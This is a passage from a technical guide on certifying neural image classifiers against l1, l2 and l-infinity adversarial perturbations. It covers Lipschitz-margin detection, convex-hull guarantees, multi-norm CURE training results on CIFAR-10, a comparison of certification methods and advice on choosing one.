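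If retraining is impossible, the same inequality can support a weaker guarantee. An attack that changes a correct prediction starts from an input where the new class scores below the correct one. Within radius ε, the attack can give the new class a lead of at most Lε, so a detector that refuses every input with a margin of Lε or less catches all such attacks. It also refuses clean inputs with margins that small. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for l2 in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. The known global bounds on L for standard networks are too large to be useful, so they estimate L from nearby inputs. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detectors refused every adversarial example tested, but only 62% to 82% of these refusals came with a proof. At an l2 radius of 0.5, one detector also refused 93.6% of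 clean images, though adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%.

### From two norms to all of them

Some applications need protection against several kinds of change. Croce and Hein derive a guarantee for every lp norm from an l1 radius and an l-infinity radius. Let ρ1 be the l1 distance from the input to the nearest boundary of its linear region or decision boundary within that region, and let ρ∞ be the corresponding l-infinity distance. The l1 ball of radius ρ1, the l-infinity ball of radius ρ∞ and their convex hull then all lie inside the region. The margin is linear there, so the network is robust on the whole hull.

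The vertex formula shows that the hull contains an l2 ball of radius √(ρ1ρ∞). The maximum fall of a linear function with coefficient vector c over the hull, measured from the center, is the larger of ρ1 · max |ck| and ρ∞ · Σ |ck|, since the function's lowest value is in one of the two balls. The larger of two numbers is at least the square root of their product, and the product of max |ck| and Σ |ck| is at least the squared length of c. The maximum fall over the hull is therefore at least √(ρ1ρ∞) times the length of c, which is the maximum fall over the l2 ball. This is true for every c, so the hull contains the l2 ball.

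Croce and Hein's exact formula gives this value whenever ρ1/ρ∞ is a whole number, and a slightly larger one otherwise. The result doesn't depend on the input dimension, whereas the l2 ball inside the union of the two balls shrinks as the dimension grows. For CIFAR-10, using the hull can multiply the l2 radius by up to about 5.3.

The argument requires an existing l1 certificate, and it fails if the balls extend outside the linear region. Linear regions around images are usually tiny, so Croce and Hein add a training penalty, MMR-Universal. This penalty is positive whenever the nearest region boundaries or decision boundaries are closer than a chosen l1 distance or a chosen l-infinity distance. On four datasets, the resulting networks had nontrivial guarantees for l1, l2 and l-infinity at the same time.

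For larger sets, a bound-propagation program could work on the hull directly by subtracting the larger of the two falls where it now uses the vertex formula. Certifying the two balls separately would not certify the hull, because the program may use a different linear function for each ball.

### Train against several kinds of change

Jiang and colleagues train networks to be robust under several norms without requiring large linear regions. For each training image, they search for one adversarial example in the l2 ball and another in the l-infinity ball. They then use interval propagation to bound the network's outputs over a small box around each example, and train on those bounds. One version trains on the larger of the two losses. The full version, CURE-Scratch, also encourages the network to have similar margins under both norms and adds useful parts of the weight updates from ordinary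 training.

The table gives results for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, as percentages of test images. The radii are 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 1 for l1, and the last column shows the percentage of images with all three guarantees.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| l2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
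| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

Training for l-infinity alone gives almost no l1 guarantee, and training for both norms raises the combined figure by more than 20 points. But training for l2 alone gives the best l1 result. The l2-trained network also does best on MNIST, where it reaches 94.7% at an l1 radius of 2, compared with 71.5% for CURE-Scratch. At the CIFAR-10 radii, much of the l1 ball is inside the l2 ball, since a change of l1 norm 1 spread evenly over four or more coordinates has an l2 norm of at most 0.5. If l1 changes are the only concern, training for every norm reduces accuracy in exchange for guarantees that aren't needed.

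The three-point difference between the two CURE versions should not be the basis for a choice, because Le and Cao found that certified accuracy can vary greatly with the random seed. They also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points, and none reported confidence intervals.

### Compare the certificates

At an l1 radius of 1 on CIFAR-10, the l2-trained network above reaches 75.8%, and deterministic smoothing reached 63.1% in 2021. These figures don't show that the first method is better, because the networks and training procedures were different. The methods are easier to compare by the kind of guarantee they give and the computation they require.

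| Method | Is it a proof? | Which classifier? | Certainty | Cost per image | Largest l1 tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent with the vertex formula | Only with a bound on the remainder | The original | None without that bound | One forward and one backward pass | No certificates without further checks |
| CROWN | Yes | The original | Certain | A backward pass for every layer | CIFAR-10, six hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs |
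| Relaxation at the vertices | Yes | The original | Certain | About 0.05 seconds | CIFAR-10, 49,402 ReLUs |
| Sampled smoothing | Yes, statistical | The vote | Usually 99.9% | About 100,000 runs | ImageNet |
| Deterministic smoothing | Yes | The vote | Certain for standard image files | Up to about 3,100 runs in the tests | ImageNet |
| Linearised smoothing | No | An approximation to the vote | None | One run, a derivative calculation and cheap samples | ImageNet |
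| Lipschitz-limited network | Yes | A network built with the limit | Certain | One run | Most constructions target l2 |
| Convex hull of two balls | Yes, inside one linear region | The original | Certain | Distances to all region boundaries | Four datasets, with special training |

"Certain" here assumes exact arithmetic, or a program that accounts for rounding.

### Choose a method

For a small network that is already trained, attacks, including a test of the ball's vertices, are a good first step because a single adversarial example proves that the network is not robust on the ball. If the attacks fail, the next step is to check whether the ball lies inside one linear region, where the vertex formula is exact. If it does not, bound propagation with the l1 norm comes next, followed by the relaxation at the vertices. If the bound is still negative, the last step is to split the undecided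 ReLUs, which takes the most computation. None of these steps changes the network.

For a large image classifier, bound propagation will probably be too loose at any radius of interest. Smoothing is more realistic if the application can use the vote as its prediction and allow time for thousands of runs. Fine-tuning on noisy images should also be planned for, since the vote certified little without it. For standard image files, deterministic smoothing is a good default because it needs fewer runs and has no sampling error. However, it requires training with the threshold noise, so sampling with the pixel-range formula is a better fit for a classifier already trained on additive uniform noise. If the application allows only one run per image and no retraining, none of these methods is likely to provide a useful l1 certificate, and a strong attack is the best available test.

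For a model still to be trained, the choice depends on which input changes matter and how fast predictions must be. A Lipschitz-limited design suits strict time limits. If only l1 changes matter, the design should preferably use column-sum limits, though much less experience has been published with these than with l2 designs. If the deployed network must be an ordinary one, it should be trained with certified bounds and verified afterwards. Jiang and colleagues' results make l2 training a sensible baseline for l1, and their combined method is worth its loss of accuracy only if l-infinity changes matter too. With any method, it is best to train several seeds, choose among them on validation images and report the certified accuracy on separate test images.
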